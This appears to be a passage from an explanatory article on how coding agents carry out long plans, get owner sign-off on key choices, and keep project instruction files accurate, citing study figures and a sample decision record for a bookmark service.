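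Experienced developers cope with long plans by having the agent carry them out in small pieces. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. This leaves many chances to change course, but it doesn't help much if the agent creates the database at step three and the user first thinks about storage at step forty.

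Separate questions make a choice harder to miss, but participants in the Aporia experiment sometimes didn't know how their decisions were related or when they had answered enough questions. Three also had trouble changing direction partway through. For a small service, the agent can put the two or three choices that need sign-off at the top of a short plan, each with its own question, and write records for the rest.

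Records are useful only if they stay true. Ghimire and Damian found that instruction files usually describe a project's layout correctly. Of 41,090 statements about file and folder locations, an estimated 2.2% were wrong. When the code moved and made a statement false, developers or their agents had corrected or removed it by the end of the study in 61% of cases, most often in the same commit.

Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of these rules when the teams wrote them, and nearly all 33 were still broken at the end, though Ghimire and Damian followed a typical file for only about two months. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. The teams had mostly written down the architecture they wanted the code to have.

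A person who finds a hundred exceptions to a rule will probably ask a colleague about it, but an agent may follow either the rule or the existing code. One project banned a library while 132 places in its code still imported it, but the team explained in the project's file that it was actively removing the library, and the number of imports later fell to 74. Ghimire and Damian recommend this kind of explanation, which gives the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

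A record for the bookmark service could follow the same advice:

> Bookmarks are stored in a PostgreSQL database run by a hosting company. The owner approved this on 3 March, expecting about three customer companies and knowing of no limits on where their data can go. We rejected a file because it would tie the service to one server, and our own database server because nobody has time to run it. Only the storage module may use the database library. The export script still breaks this rule and should move to the storage module. We should reconsider the hosted database if a customer wants its data kept in-house.

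Before saving this record, the agent should search the code for other exceptions, which takes seconds. It should also record accurately who made the decision. In the workflow that Klatt and colleagues describe, a document names the agent until an expert has reviewed it. If the owner of the bookmark service never replied, the agent should record that it chose the database itself and that nobody has approved the choice, so the next reader knows the question is still open.
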